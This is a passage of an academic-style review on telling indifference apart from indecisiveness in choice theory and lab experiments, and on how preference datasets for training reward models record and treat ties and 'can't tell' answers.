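Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, argues that one-shot choices cannot distinguish indifference from indecisiveness, but a sequence of trades can. Trading between incomparable options can leave a person worse off, while trading only between options they are indifferent between never does.

If an interface repeatedly offers to replace the current draft, an indecisive annotator can end up with a draft she considers worse than the one she started with. She starts with A+, accepts B because she can't rank the two, and later accepts A for the same reason. The annotator who adds up points would refuse the first exchange.

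The definition behind this test is close to Eliaz and Ok's. In *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (2025), Mandler defines two options as indifferent when they have the same sets of better and worse options, and shows that this is equivalent to the definition by trades. He also concludes that once preferences can be incomplete, many pairs have no preference between them, but true indifference almost disappears. If that holds for annotators, reading every tie as "equally good" would usually be wrong, except where responses are near-copies or differ in ways that don't matter to the annotator. The claim is theoretical, though, and does not measure how often annotators overlook differences or hurry.

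In *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, Danan uses a discontinuity in choice behaviour to identify when a person has selected an option without strictly preferring it. Suppose the annotator who adds up points is indifferent between A and B and happens to pick A. If B then becomes even slightly kinder, she switches to B. A strict preference for A would normally survive a small enough change. The indecisive annotator, however, might keep picking A after B improves slightly, so her failure to switch does not show that she preferred A. Testing for a discontinuity also requires much finer changes than anyone can reliably make to a text.

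Permission to choose nothing gives a more direct test. Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, quotes an anecdote about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, could not decide between them and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. In Gerasimou's model, a person chooses an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise declines to choose. He proves that four axioms characterise this behaviour:

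- Desirability: the person accepts any option offered alone.
- WARP, in a form suited to refusals: if the person ever chooses $x$ and rejects $y$ from the same menu, then $y$ is never choosable when $x$ is available.
- Contraction consistency: an option choosable from a menu stays choosable when other options leave it.
- Strong expansion: if $x$ is choosable from a menu containing $y$, and $y$ is choosable from a second menu, then $x$ is choosable from the two menus combined.

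A person is indifferent between two options if, on every menu containing both, one is an acceptable choice whenever the other is. The options are incomparable if the person never chooses either when both are available. In our example, the annotator who adds up points would mark both A and B as acceptable choices, and the indecisive annotator would decline to choose. She would also decline when offered A+ and B, or all three responses, because neither menu has a response that she considers at least as good as all the others.

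Gerasimou points out two differences between his model and Eliaz and Ok's. In theirs, evidence of indecisiveness always comes with a violation of WARP, whereas people in his model never violate WARP when they choose. His model also needs no regularity condition, because a refusal to choose is evidence of indecisiveness even without a third option.

People also decline to choose for reasons other than indecisiveness, which weakens this test. Gerasimou himself models two such reasons, options that are not good enough and menus that are too complex. An annotator who rejects two poor answers, or gives up on two very long ones, could look indecisive. Asking whether each response would be acceptable alone helps with poor answers, but it doesn't show whether comparing them was too much work.

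### When the same person chooses differently each time

Many interfaces record only one selection per menu. An indecisive annotator might pick A over B, B over A+ and A+ over A. These choices form a cycle if they are read as strict preferences, although each was reasonable for someone who picks any undominated response. Repeating the comparisons can show that some of the selections were arbitrary.

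Ok and Tserenjigmid extend Eliaz and Ok's method to such data. They count an option as choosable if the person picks it with a probability above zero. Two of their conditions then correspond to the explanations we want to separate:

- Choice is "induced by indifference" if the options picked with positive probability are always the best ones under some complete preorder.
- Choice is "induced by lack of strict preference" if they are always the undominated ones under some regular preorder, which may have gaps.

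One of their examples has the same structure as ours. Suppose an annotator picks B half the time against either A or A+, always picks A+ over A, and picks A+ and B equally often when offered all three. Incomparability can explain these choices, but indifference can't, because if A and A+ were each equal to B, they would also be equal to each other.

However, the method depends on whether a probability is exactly zero. In another example from Ok and Tserenjigmid, a person picks $x$ over $y$ 99% of the time. Formally this fits indifference, but they find it more plausible that the person prefers $x$ and occasionally makes a mistake or changes mood. If our indecisive annotator picked A over A+ even once in a hundred comparisons, the strict preference needed to separate A from B would disappear. A Bradley–Terry model has this problem with every pair, because it always gives both responses some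 chance of winning. A developer would have to choose a cutoff, such as treating 95% as a strict preference, without guidance from the theory.

Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They also find that some standard random choice models that assign each option a utility fit the incomplete-preference description. In the threshold Luce model, for example, the gaps in preference correspond to differences in utility too small to notice, so passing the test does not establish that the person has conflicting values.

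### What a threshold can imitate

The same difficulty arises without randomness. An annotator with a single utility $U$ may notice only differences larger than a fixed threshold $s$. If $U(A) = 0$, $U(B) = 0.7s$ and $U(A^+) = 1.4s$, she notices only the difference between A+ and A. If she is willing to choose any response that she does not notice to be worse than another on the menu, her choices match the indecisive annotator's on all four menus.

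Eliaz and Ok's test therefore classifies A and B as incomparable for her. Mandler's trades give the same result, since she could swap A+ for B and then B for A without noticing a loss, and end with a response she recognises as worse than A+. Yet her utilities are complete and rank B above A. A developer can therefore describe her with one reward function, but not the annotator with two conflicting criteria. A reward model could in principle place B between A and A+ by using comparisons with other responses.

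A longer chain of improvements can distinguish indecisiveness from indifference. We can add M = (3.5, 1.5), halfway between A and A+. The indecisive annotator considers M better than A, and A+ better than M, since each step raises both scores. She can't rank any of the three against B, which has less candour and more kindness than all of them.

A fixed threshold cannot produce these answers. Two noticed improvements put A+ more than $2s$ above A, but B can lie within $s$ of both only if A and A+ are at most $2s$ apart. Luce studied preferences with a fixed threshold in 1956, and theorists call the resulting pattern of strict preferences a semiorder. In a semiorder, if one option is noticeably better than a second, and the second is noticeably better than a third, then any fourth option must be noticeably better than the third or noticeably worse than the first.

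The three kinds of annotator now give different answers. For the threshold annotator, the table assumes that M has a utility of $0.7s$.

| Comparison | Adds up points | Cannot trade off candour and kindness | Has a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| A and A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+ and B | A+ | No preference | No preference |
| A and M | M | M | No preference |
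| M and A+ | A+ | A+ | No preference |

The chain does not rule out a threshold that varies. An annotator might judge some responses much less precisely than others, for example because they are long or concern an unfamiliar subject. We can represent each response as an interval on the scale and assume that she notices a difference only when two intervals do not overlap. A very wide interval for B could then overlap the intervals for A, M and A+, even if those three do not overlap one another.

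Improving both original responses deals with this. Let B+ = (2, 4). The indecisive annotator prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but cannot rank A+ against B or B+ against A. Intervals can't reproduce these answers. Since A+ does not lie wholly above B, the bottom of A+ is no higher than the top of B, which is below the bottom of B+. Likewise, the bottom of B+ is no higher than the top of A, which is below the bottom of A+. The bottom of A+ would then have to be below itself, which is impossible. A fixed threshold is the special case in which all intervals have the same length, so it can't reproduce these answers either.

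Both designs can miss narrow gaps. Suppose an annotator thinks a point of kindness is worth between 0.9 and 1.1 points of candour, and ranks one response above another only if it is at least as good at every rate in that range. She can't rank A and B, because A is better at 0.9 and worse at 1.1. Adding 0.2 points of candour to A makes it at least as good at every rate and better at most of them. If she can't notice a change that small, the first improvement she does notice will lead her to rank A above B, so she will look indifferent when she is actually indecisive.

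### What a labelling protocol would have to collect

These results suggest that a developer could find out what a no-preference label on A and B means by having the same annotator also compare A with A+, B with B+, A+ with B, and B+ with A. Each label needs four more comparisons, so 10,000 labels would need 40,000 before any repeats. A random sample of the labels would require fewer comparisons and still show roughly how common each pattern is.

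If the annotator prefers each improved response to both originals, her answers fit indifference or a gap too narrow to detect. If she prefers A+ to B but not B+ to A, a small unnoticed advantage for A can explain the result. If she notices both improvements but cannot rank either improved response against the other original, no single scale with a fixed or varying threshold fits her answers. A middle step such as M helps check for a fixed threshold only if she notices both halves of the improvement.

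The annotator has to consider the improved versions better than the originals, so the test has to include comparisons of A with A+ and B with B+. A rewrite meant to make A more candid may also make it colder, and its failure to beat B is then weak evidence about the original gap. The same annotator must also make every comparison, because pooled answers from people with different priorities can have the same pattern as one person's indecision.

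Annotators should be able to mark several responses as acceptable. If they must pick one, the developer has to repeat the menu and see whether the answer changes. Even then, an annotator who picks at random between two responses has a 1 in 16 chance of giving the same answer five times in a row, and one who habitually picks the first response may never vary. Letting annotators mark several responses does not completely solve the problem, since they may mark only one even when another would do equally well. Larger menus help with this. If an annotator marks both A and B as acceptable when offered only those two, but marks B and rejects A when A+ is also present, her choices violate WARP in the way that Eliaz and Ok's test relies on.

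*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment that aimed to recover strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness from the same person's choices. Giving annotators a separate option to decline would add the information that Gerasimou's model uses, and they could also give a reason, such as "both are poor" or "I don't know the subject".

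Developers often have to work with comparisons that someone has already collected, and these rarely include the right menus. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, studied how to test whether choices fit incomplete preferences when the observer cannot choose the menus. They found that the test becomes computationally hard once completeness is dropped. An isolated pair has the opposite problem, because it is too easy to explain. If an annotator has compared only A and B, no third option can separate them, so her answer fits indifference, incomparability and a threshold alike. The regular preorder then makes A and B equally good by default.

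## Laboratory experiments with people who may decline to choose

*Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness* (2005) points out that whatever an indecisive person selects when she must pick one of two options, she could also have selected if her preferences were complete. Economists have therefore run experiments in which participants can postpone a choice, leave it to chance or mark several options as acceptable. Most of these experiments put a small price on at least one such answer, so that participants don't give it merely for convenience.

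### Gerasimou's gift cards

Gerasimou's experiment took place at the University of St Andrews between 2019 and 2021 with 282 participants, half in a forced-choice treatment and half in a free-choice treatment. The options were six bundles, each made up of two £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop or restaurants. Each participant saw 50 menus in random order, 15 with two bundles, 20 with three and 15 with four.

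Participants in both treatments could tick as many bundles as they liked. Those in the forced-choice treatment had to tick at least one, while those in the free-choice treatment could select "I'm not choosing now" instead of ticking any.

Each participant started with £2.40. At the end, a random draw picked one of the 50 menus, and the participant's reward depended on their earlier decision on that menu.

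| Earlier decision | Bundle received | Cash kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked everything | One at random | £2.40 |
| Ticked some bundles and now takes one of them | Participant's pick | £2.40 |
| Ticked some bundles and now takes a different one | Participant's pick | £1.20 |
| Declined to choose | Participant's pick | £2.10 |

A participant who prefers one bundle has a reason not to tick everything, because the draw might produce a worse one. An indifferent participant loses nothing by ticking everything. Declining to choose from a menu costs 30p, but only if that menu comes up, so each refusal costs 0.6p on average. An indecisive participant might pay this or might tick everything and leave the result to chance, so ticking everything doesn't prove indifference.

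Gerasimou excluded nine people who always declined or always ticked everything. He compared the decisions of the other 273 with three models:

- Under utility maximisation, a person has a complete ranking and ticks the best bundles on the menu.
- Under undominated choice, which is Eliaz and Ok's account, a person may have gaps in their preferences and ticks every undominated bundle.
- Under dominant choice, which is Gerasimou's own model of refusals, a person ticks only bundles at least as good as all the others, and otherwise declines.

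Gerasimou scored the mismatch between each decision and a model's prediction from 0 to 1. If a model predicts two bundles and the participant ticks only one of them, the mismatch is 0.5. If the participant ticks only a bundle the model does not predict, it is 1. For each model, a program searched all possible preferences over six bundles for those with the lowest total mismatch. He counted a participant as well explained if this total was 5 or less over the 50 decisions. Among 10,000 simulated participants per treatment who chose at random, the lowest total was about 14.

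| Best-fitting model | Forced choice (138 people) | Free choice (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) |
| Undominated choice with gaps | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) |
| Dominant choice with gaps | 0 | 37 (27%) |
| No model fits well | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) |

Across both treatments, utility maximisation best explained 33% of participants and the two models with gaps best explained 22%. The zero for dominant choice is unsurprising, because that model predicts refusals and the forced-choice treatment didn't allow any.

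### Separating the two states in one person's choices

Under dominant choice, a participant ticks equally good bundles together or not at all, and never ticks either of two incomparable bundles when both are on the menu. Of the 37 people this model fitted best, 30 had preferences that included both indifference and incomparability.

Under undominated choice, separating indifference from indecisiveness depends on Eliaz and Ok's third-option test. Sixteen of the 23 people who fitted this model best had preferences that allow it. But their choices would look the same if they had been indecisive about every unranked pair, so this evidence depends on Eliaz and Ok's regularity assumption. The 30 people under dominant choice are better evidence that both states occur in one person.

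Indifference was common even among people whose preferences were incomplete. This seems to conflict with Mandler's conclusion that true indifference almost disappears once preferences can be incomplete. Gerasimou had found a result similar to Mandler's for options that vary continuously, but he argues that it does not carry over to a short list of separate options. The gift cards may also have made indifference more likely, since all bundles had the same face value and each card appeared in two of them.

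The ticks are harder to interpret on larger menus. In the forced-choice treatment, participants ticked both bundles on 16.2% of the two-bundle menus, or about 2.4 of the 15. Each pair of bundles also appears in four of the 20 three-bundle menus, so if participants followed any of the three models exactly, their ticks on those menus would contain at most 9.7 unranked pairs. Their actual ticks contain about 13.4, and the free-choice treatment has a similar excess.

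The payment rules suggest one reason. A participant who ticked two bundles out of three could later pick either and still keep the full £2.40, so ticking several bundles, but not all, was a free way to postpone the decision. Gerasimou acknowledges that the rules allow people to tick inferior bundles, but argues that doing so brings no benefit and takes extra effort. But a participant who hasn't made up her mind benefits from keeping the choice open. The two-bundle menus don't have this problem, because ticking both leads to a random draw.

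### What forcing a choice does

The two-bundle menus also show what participants do when they cannot decline.

| Answer on two-bundle menus | Forced choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked one | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| Ticked both | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| Declined | Not available | 12.0% |

If the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike, removing the option to decline turned about nine of the twelve percentage points of refusals into single ticks and about three into ticks for both. Most of the hidden indecision would then look like strict preference, and a developer who examined only the ties would miss it. However, Gerasimou ran the free-choice sessions in September 2019 and the forced-choice sessions in January 2020 and September 2021, so differences between the groups could also have contributed.

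Forced choices were also less consistent. When refusals are ignored, 17 of the 135 free-choice participants made choices that fitted a complete ranking perfectly, compared with 5 of the 138 forced-choice participants. People who decline make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To allow for this, Gerasimou simulated people who chose at random from only the menus where a given participant had made a choice. Essentially none of the simulated people were perfectly consistent, so chance doesn't explain the consistency of the 17 free-choice participants.

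In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) had earlier studied the effect of forcing people to choose, using five headsets with similar prices but different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. Participants saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets and could choose only one from each. Those in the free-choice treatment could also decline. One participant in four won a headset. Winners who had declined paid £1 in the 2013–14 experiment and 50p in the 2018 one, while those who changed to another headset paid £4 and £6 respectively.

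After exclusions, the two experiments together had 128 forced-choice and 154 free-choice participants. About 35% of the free-choice group declined to choose at least once, and these participants declined on nearly half of the menus. In the combined data, 71% of the free-choice group made fully consistent choices, compared with 57% of the forced-choice group. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the difference within each experiment is not.

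Much of the gap may arise because free-choice participants made fewer choices. Random choosers restricted to the menus where these participants had chosen were fully consistent 9.8% of the time, while random choosers in the forced-choice treatment almost never were. After subtracting these rates, Costa-Gomes and colleagues get 60.9% for free choice and 57.0% for forced choice, which reduces the gap from 14 points to about 4.

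A personality questionnaire gives better evidence about who is affected. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I delay deciding". Among the least indecisive third, forcing made no clear difference, with 70% consistent under forced choice and 72% under free choice. Among the most indecisive third, 47% were consistent under forced choice and 78% under free choice (p = 0.003). These percentages are not adjusted for the number of choices. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after making their choices, so they could have described themselves as indecisive because they had just declined several times.

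Practice reduced the effect. The odds of an inconsistent decision fell by about 5% with each new menu in the forced-choice treatment but showed no clear trend in the free-choice treatment. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded everyone's first five decisions, the unadjusted gap in consistency fell from 14 points to 8. Some participants seem to have worked out their preferences while choosing.

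A third experiment, which used lotteries instead of headsets, found no overall difference between forced and free choice. People who declined to choose were more consistent than those who could have declined but didn't, and than those who had to choose. This is weaker evidence, because people decided for themselves whether to decline, and those who did may differ in other ways.

### Why people decline

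Some people decline even when there is nothing to compare, so a refusal to choose does not always mean that the person could not compare the options. The first headset experiment included five menus with only one headset each. Declining on such a menu makes no sense under any of the models, because a participant who declined and won would pay £1 and receive the same headset anyway. Even so, 58 people, more than a third of the free-choice group, declined on at least one of these menus. They may have misunderstood the rules, disliked the headset or got into the habit of declining. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them and report that the main results become statistically stronger if they are kept in.

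A wish to save effort doesn't explain the refusals well either. On two-bundle menus, Gerasimou's participants took an average of 6.2 seconds to decline, 6.0 to tick one bundle and 7.9 to tick both. On four-bundle menus, they took 12.7 seconds to decline and 9.0 to tick one bundle. Some of the extra time came from scrolling, since "I'm not choosing now" was always at the bottom of the list. Nobody could leave in the first 50 minutes, so participants had little to gain by rushing. In the headset experiments, participants were no more likely to decline on later menus than on earlier ones, which suggests that tiredness wasn't the main cause.

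Caution is a more plausible alternative explanation. In the first headset experiment, participants knew that they could try the headsets before making a final choice, so some may have declined to learn more first. The second experiment removed this opportunity, and participants declined about as often, on an average of 4.8 menus compared with 3.8 in the first. However, declining also cost less in the second experiment, which could have hidden a drop caused by removing the opportunity to learn more.

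Gerasimou found that participants declined to choose on 12% of two-bundle menus, 7% of three-bundle menus and 4% of four-bundle menus. Choice overload, in which people give up because there are too many options, should produce the opposite pattern. The theory of incomplete preferences allows either. If a person can't rank her two favourite bundles against each other but can rank the other four, she declines whenever both favourites are present, which happens on 1 of the 15 two-bundle menus and 6 of the 15 four-bundle menus. If she has one clear favourite and can't rank any of the other five, she declines whenever the favourite is missing, which happens on 10 of the two-bundle menus and 5 of the four-bundle menus.

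Participants could postpone for free by ticking several bundles, but only on the larger menus, which could also explain Gerasimou's pattern. In the headset experiments, participants could choose only one item and so could not postpone this way, and menu size had no clear effect on refusals.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also report that, for 81% of the people who declined, dominant choice explains their behaviour better than utility maximisation does. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because utility maximisation never predicts a refusal, so every refusal counts against it, whatever the reason. Perfect fits are more informative, and dominant choice fitted 30% of these people perfectly. One of them chose headset $v$ over $w$ and $y$, and $z$ over $w$ and $y$. She declined to choose between $v$ and $z$, and declined again when offered all four. Someone who declined out of habit would be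 unlikely to follow this pattern by accident.

### Could it be noise?

A person with a complete ranking who makes occasional mistakes can appear to have gaps in her preferences. Six bundles can be arranged in 209,527 preorders, of which only 4,683 are complete, so models that allow gaps have many more ways to fit the same mistakes. Gerasimou favoured utility maximisation when models fit equally well, but this does not help if a more flexible model fits slightly better by chance.

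How serious this problem is depends partly on how much better the models with gaps fitted. Where such a model fitted best, the total mismatch for utility maximisation was higher by an average of 1.4 under forced choice and 5.7 under free choice. A few careless ticks could easily produce a difference of 1.4 over 50 decisions. A difference of 5.7 is harder to explain this way, although it includes the automatic penalty for refusals.

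Gerasimou also fitted the models to the first and second halves of each person's decisions. Under forced choice, the same model fitted best in both halves and overall for 50 of the 77 people whose decisions the models explained well. Under free choice, this was true of only 15 out of 74. Another 17 moved from a model with gaps in the first half to utility maximisation in the second, while 8 moved the other way. The move to utility maximisation suggests that some people's gaps were temporary and that they settled their preferences as they went along. Each half had only 25 decisions, so some of the instability may be due to a lack of data. These results support the claim that many people sometimes behave as if they have gaps in their preferences, but they don't support sorting individuals firmly into types.

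In an experiment, Bouacida offered participants menus of small tasks, paid them a little extra for each additional task they selected, and then assigned them one of their selections at random. Complete preferences could explain 40% of the observed choices, and incomplete preferences or a threshold for noticing differences did not explain more. Bouacida also found that indifference was widespread. Participants couldn't decline to choose, so the experiment tested undominated choice, not Gerasimou's model of refusals. The results agree with those from Gerasimou's forced-choice treatment, where allowing for incomplete preferences improved the fit only slightly and for few people.

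Repeating the same menu is a more direct way to look for noise. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) repeated 15 menus of lotteries without giving feedback. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants saw each menu five times and could decline to choose. Both papers examine whether people who change their answers are learning or indifferent. An indecisive person might change her answers too, so repetition is most useful together with an option to decline.

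### Paying to wait or to randomise

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer tested for indecisiveness in 2006 by offering people slightly better prizes if they committed to an option instead of postponing the decision. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, participants could commit to a lottery, commit to a sure amount of cash or keep both available. A week later, the experimenters drew one decision at random, and participants who had kept both options then chose between them. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted participants as indecisive if they gave up both improved prizes to keep the choice open.

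As in the small-improvement test, an indifferent person would take either improved prize. But a person with a complete ranking today might also pay to wait if she expects her mood or her need for cash to change. The design rules out simple indifference but does not distinguish indecisiveness from a wish for flexibility.

Other experiments let participants leave the choice to chance. In 2019 Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl asked people to choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds for the same two amounts of money, or to let a random device decide. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half the participants chose the random device more than once. Someone indifferent on one menu of options should prefer the lottery on the next if its odds have improved, so indifference does not easily explain repeated randomising. Cettolin and Riedl argued that no standard model of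 choice under unknown odds fits this behaviour in their sequence of menus if it assumes that preferences are complete.

Cettolin and Riedl then offered the random device for a small fee. Among the people who had used it repeatedly, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. They interpreted the first group as indecisive in beliefs, as in Bewley's model, and the second as people who like to randomise. The fee separates people who accept a coin toss because they have no preference from people who value the toss itself.

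Without such a check, randomising is ambiguous. In a 2021 study, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva let participants set the probability of receiving each of two lotteries, in steps of 0.1. Participants often chose to randomise, and when one option was a sure payment, they did so over a wide range of amounts. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledged that incomplete preferences would explain this, but so would complete preferences that violate the independence axiom, since a person with such preferences can prefer a mixture to either of its parts.

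In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) worked out which choices under uncertainty are consistent with broad classes of complete preferences, and treated any other choices as evidence that a person cannot rank the options. Choices that violated standard expected utility were often inconsistent with these broader classes too. Halevy and colleagues conclude that people randomise out of indifference, as a hedge and because their preferences are incomplete. Their method provides stronger evidence for incompleteness than refusals alone, since it does not assume that everyone who avoids a choice does so for the same reason.

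Gerasimou looked for participants who liked to randomise and found only seven clear cases. None of his three models explained these seven, and they ticked everything more often than almost all of the simulated random choosers. The true number could be higher, because the design can detect such people only when they want to randomise over the whole menu. Another 21 people whom no model explained seemed to favour bundles near the top of the list, as they would if they stopped reading at the first acceptable option.

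Asking people directly whether they are unsure avoids some of these problems, but it may give them no financial reason to answer accurately. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer showed participants a list of choices between a fixed lottery and increasing amounts of cash. On each row, participants said that they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the cash, or unsure. Those who were unsure on several rows then gave a best estimate of where they would switch from the lottery to the cash. Only this estimate affected their payment. An "unsure" button would have the same weakness unless the developer checked how annotators used it.

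### From gift cards to long answers

These experiments show that people sometimes cannot or will not rank options, even for small and familiar purchases. The percentages from these experiments should not be used as estimates for annotators. Gerasimou's participants chose among rewards that they would take home, while an annotator judges text for strangers, doesn't keep the chosen response, and may have to follow a developer's guidelines instead of personal taste.

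The participants also had far more chance to settle their preferences than an annotator, who may see two long answers only once. Each of the six bundles appeared on 25 of the 50 menus, and most decisions took less than 15 seconds. Unfamiliar material could make indecision more common, but it could also lead to more mistakes, and a single comparison cannot distinguish indecision from mistakes.

Choosing between headsets is closer to weighing candour against kindness than choosing between lotteries is, because headsets have competing strengths that are hard to reduce to a sum of money. Lotteries are a better model for an annotator who compares two drug doses without knowing which is correct. Neither task involves reading several paragraphs, which someone could misread or skim.

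Annotators also have different incentives from laboratory participants, who lost money by declining and saved almost no time. An annotator paid a fixed amount per comparison gains by pressing "cannot compare" without reading, so the laboratory evidence against effort-saving as a motive does not apply. A developer could adapt the one-headset menus into a check by occasionally showing an annotator two identical responses, for which the right answer is "equally good" rather than "cannot compare". Annotators who often answer "cannot compare" on these pairs are probably also choosing it on other pairs for reasons other than being unable to compare the responses.

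## How preference datasets record and handle ties

Annotators can report only what their interface offers, just as participants in the laboratory experiments could decline to choose because the experimenters gave them a button for it. Developers then decide how to store each answer. When an annotator cannot compare two responses, the dataset may therefore record a tie, a slight preference or nothing.

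### The half-or-discard convention

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and could pick one, click "tie" or click "can't tell". The researchers recorded a tie as a soft label of one half for each clip and excluded "can't tell" answers from the training data.

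Christiano and colleagues describe a tie as a judgment that the clips are equally good, and "can't tell" as being unable to compare them. This is close to the distinction between indifference and indecisiveness, but the instructions to contractors defined the labels differently. Contractors were told to choose "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In one task, the agent had to keep a pendulum pointing upwards. According to the instructions, there would be many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tell" answers where it was off the screen. Contractors who couldn't see the pendulum lacked information, but they didn't necessarily have a gap in their preferences.

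The instructions also settled many conflicts between criteria in advance. For a hopping robot, moving to the right came first, and height mattered only as a tiebreaker. For a robot arm, staying at an intermediate distance from the target was better than being near it for part of the clip and far for the rest. A contractor who followed these rules had little reason to be indecisive about values, so discarding "can't tell" labels probably removed mostly clips that people could not see or understand. Discarding them is harder to defend for written answers, where an annotator may have no rule for weighing candour against kindness.

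Christiano and colleagues also replaced the contractors with a program that chose whichever clip had the higher true reward. In Atari games where points are rare, both clips often had a reward of zero, and the program recorded a tie. The researchers considered these ties informative as long as they were not too common. A tie from the program always meant real indifference, which is not certain of a tie from a contractor.

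### Later studies with the same two answers

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare short routes taken by a delivery van on a grid. The buttons were "left", "right", "same" and "can't tell". As in the 2017 work, the researchers recorded "same" as one half for each route and excluded "can't tell", though they noted that one might try to extract information from it.

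The researchers say people could use the last two buttons to call their preference "the same or indistinguishable". Someone who finds two routes indistinguishable may not notice a difference between them, as in a threshold model. "Can't tell" has therefore covered not understanding a clip, being unable to compare two clips, and finding two routes indistinguishable. Researchers have discarded all of these answers.

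We can roughly estimate how many answers this removed. After Knox and colleagues excluded people who misunderstood the task, 50 remained, and each had judged 40 to 50 pairs. That makes 2,000 to 2,500 answers, but the dataset contains 1,812. If every missing answer was a "can't tell", those made up between 9% and 28% of all answers. The share would be lower if some answers were missing for other reasons.

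The models that Knox and colleagues fitted to these data allow only a preference for one route or the other, so they give "same" a probability of zero. The half-and-half label lets the researchers train the models on "same" answers anyway.

The *B-Pref* benchmark (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests learning algorithms with simulated teachers instead of people. Each teacher compares two segments of robot behaviour using their true rewards, but departs from perfect judgment in one way. The "equal" teacher gives each segment a label of one half when their total rewards differ by less than a set amount. The "skip" teacher discards the comparison when both totals fall below a set level.

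Suppose both thresholds are 5. The equal teacher labels segments with totals of 50 and 52 a tie. The skip teacher discards segments with totals of 1 and 4, even though the second is better. Both segments can be ranked on the same reward scale, so the skip teacher is judging both to be bad, although Lee and colleagues call such pairs incomparable. *RIME* (2024), a later study of learning from unreliable preferences, uses the same two rules.

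On harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, agents trained by the equal or skip teacher did better than those trained by a teacher that always named the better segment. This suggests that labeling a tie can be better than naming a winner when the difference is tiny. Agents often performed poorly when their teacher chose partly at random or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

The benchmark does not show whether halving is better than discarding, because the two teachers apply them to different pairs. It also cannot show how either treatment works for indecisive annotators, since every simulated teacher has a complete underlying ranking.

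### Menus for chatbot responses

Some datasets of chatbot responses have no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, offered six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid". They left out "equally good" to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences. They cite *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) as precedent. Its weakest grade of preference reportedly combined "negligibly better" with "unsure", so annotators who saw almost no difference and annotators who didn't know which response was better would both use it, and would still have to pick a winner.

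When participants in the gift-card experiment could not decline, they seemed to choose a single option in most of the cases where they would otherwise have declined. In HelpSteer2-Preference, an indifferent annotator and an indecisive one would both have to call either A or B slightly better, so their labels would look the same as those of someone with a real but weak preference.

Annotators may then choose based on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses. They preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The "slightly better" grades, where we would expect arbitrary choices to appear, accounted for 3.7 points of this 5.1-point gap. However, the second responses also tended to score higher when annotators rated the two separately. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

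"Neither response is valid" is not a tie either, because one bad answer can be better than another. Under the guidelines for the dataset's successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators can select this option only when both responses fail seriously, scoring 1 or 2 for helpfulness. If both responses follow the prompt without a critical error, the annotator must choose between them. Yet an annotator who selects the option must begin the written explanation by calling Response 1 "as unhelpful as" Response 2, even if one scored 1 and the other scored 2.

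Chatbot Arena collected more than 240,000 votes in its first months (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). After reading two answers, a visitor clicks one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). None of the buttons is for someone who cannot compare the answers, so an indecisive visitor who finds both acceptable would probably click "tie".

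| Source | Answer or result without a winner | How common | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | "Tie" | Many expected on the pendulum task | One half each |
| Christiano and colleagues | "Can't tell" | Many expected on the pendulum task | Discarded |
| Knox and colleagues | "Same" | Part of the 1,812 stored answers | One half each |
| Knox and colleagues | "Can't tell" | Up to 28%, by the estimate above | Discarded |
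| Lee and colleagues (simulated) | "Equal" | Depends on the threshold | One half each |
| Lee and colleagues (simulated) | "Skip" | Depends on the threshold | Discarded |
| Wang and colleagues | "Neither response is valid" | With skipped tasks, left under 10% of pairs short of three labels | Discarded |
| Wang and colleagues | Average preference of zero | 22% of pairs | Discarded |
| Chatbot Arena | "Tie" or "both are bad" | Draws are 30–40% of votes | A draw counts as a win and a loss |

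### Ties that no annotator reported

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could not rate two responses as equally good, but 22% of pairs still had an overall preference of zero after averaging. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. They dropped pairs whose three labels spanned more than two points or whose rounded mean was zero.

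| Labels for one pair | Three labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Mean of −0.33, rounded to 0 and dropped |
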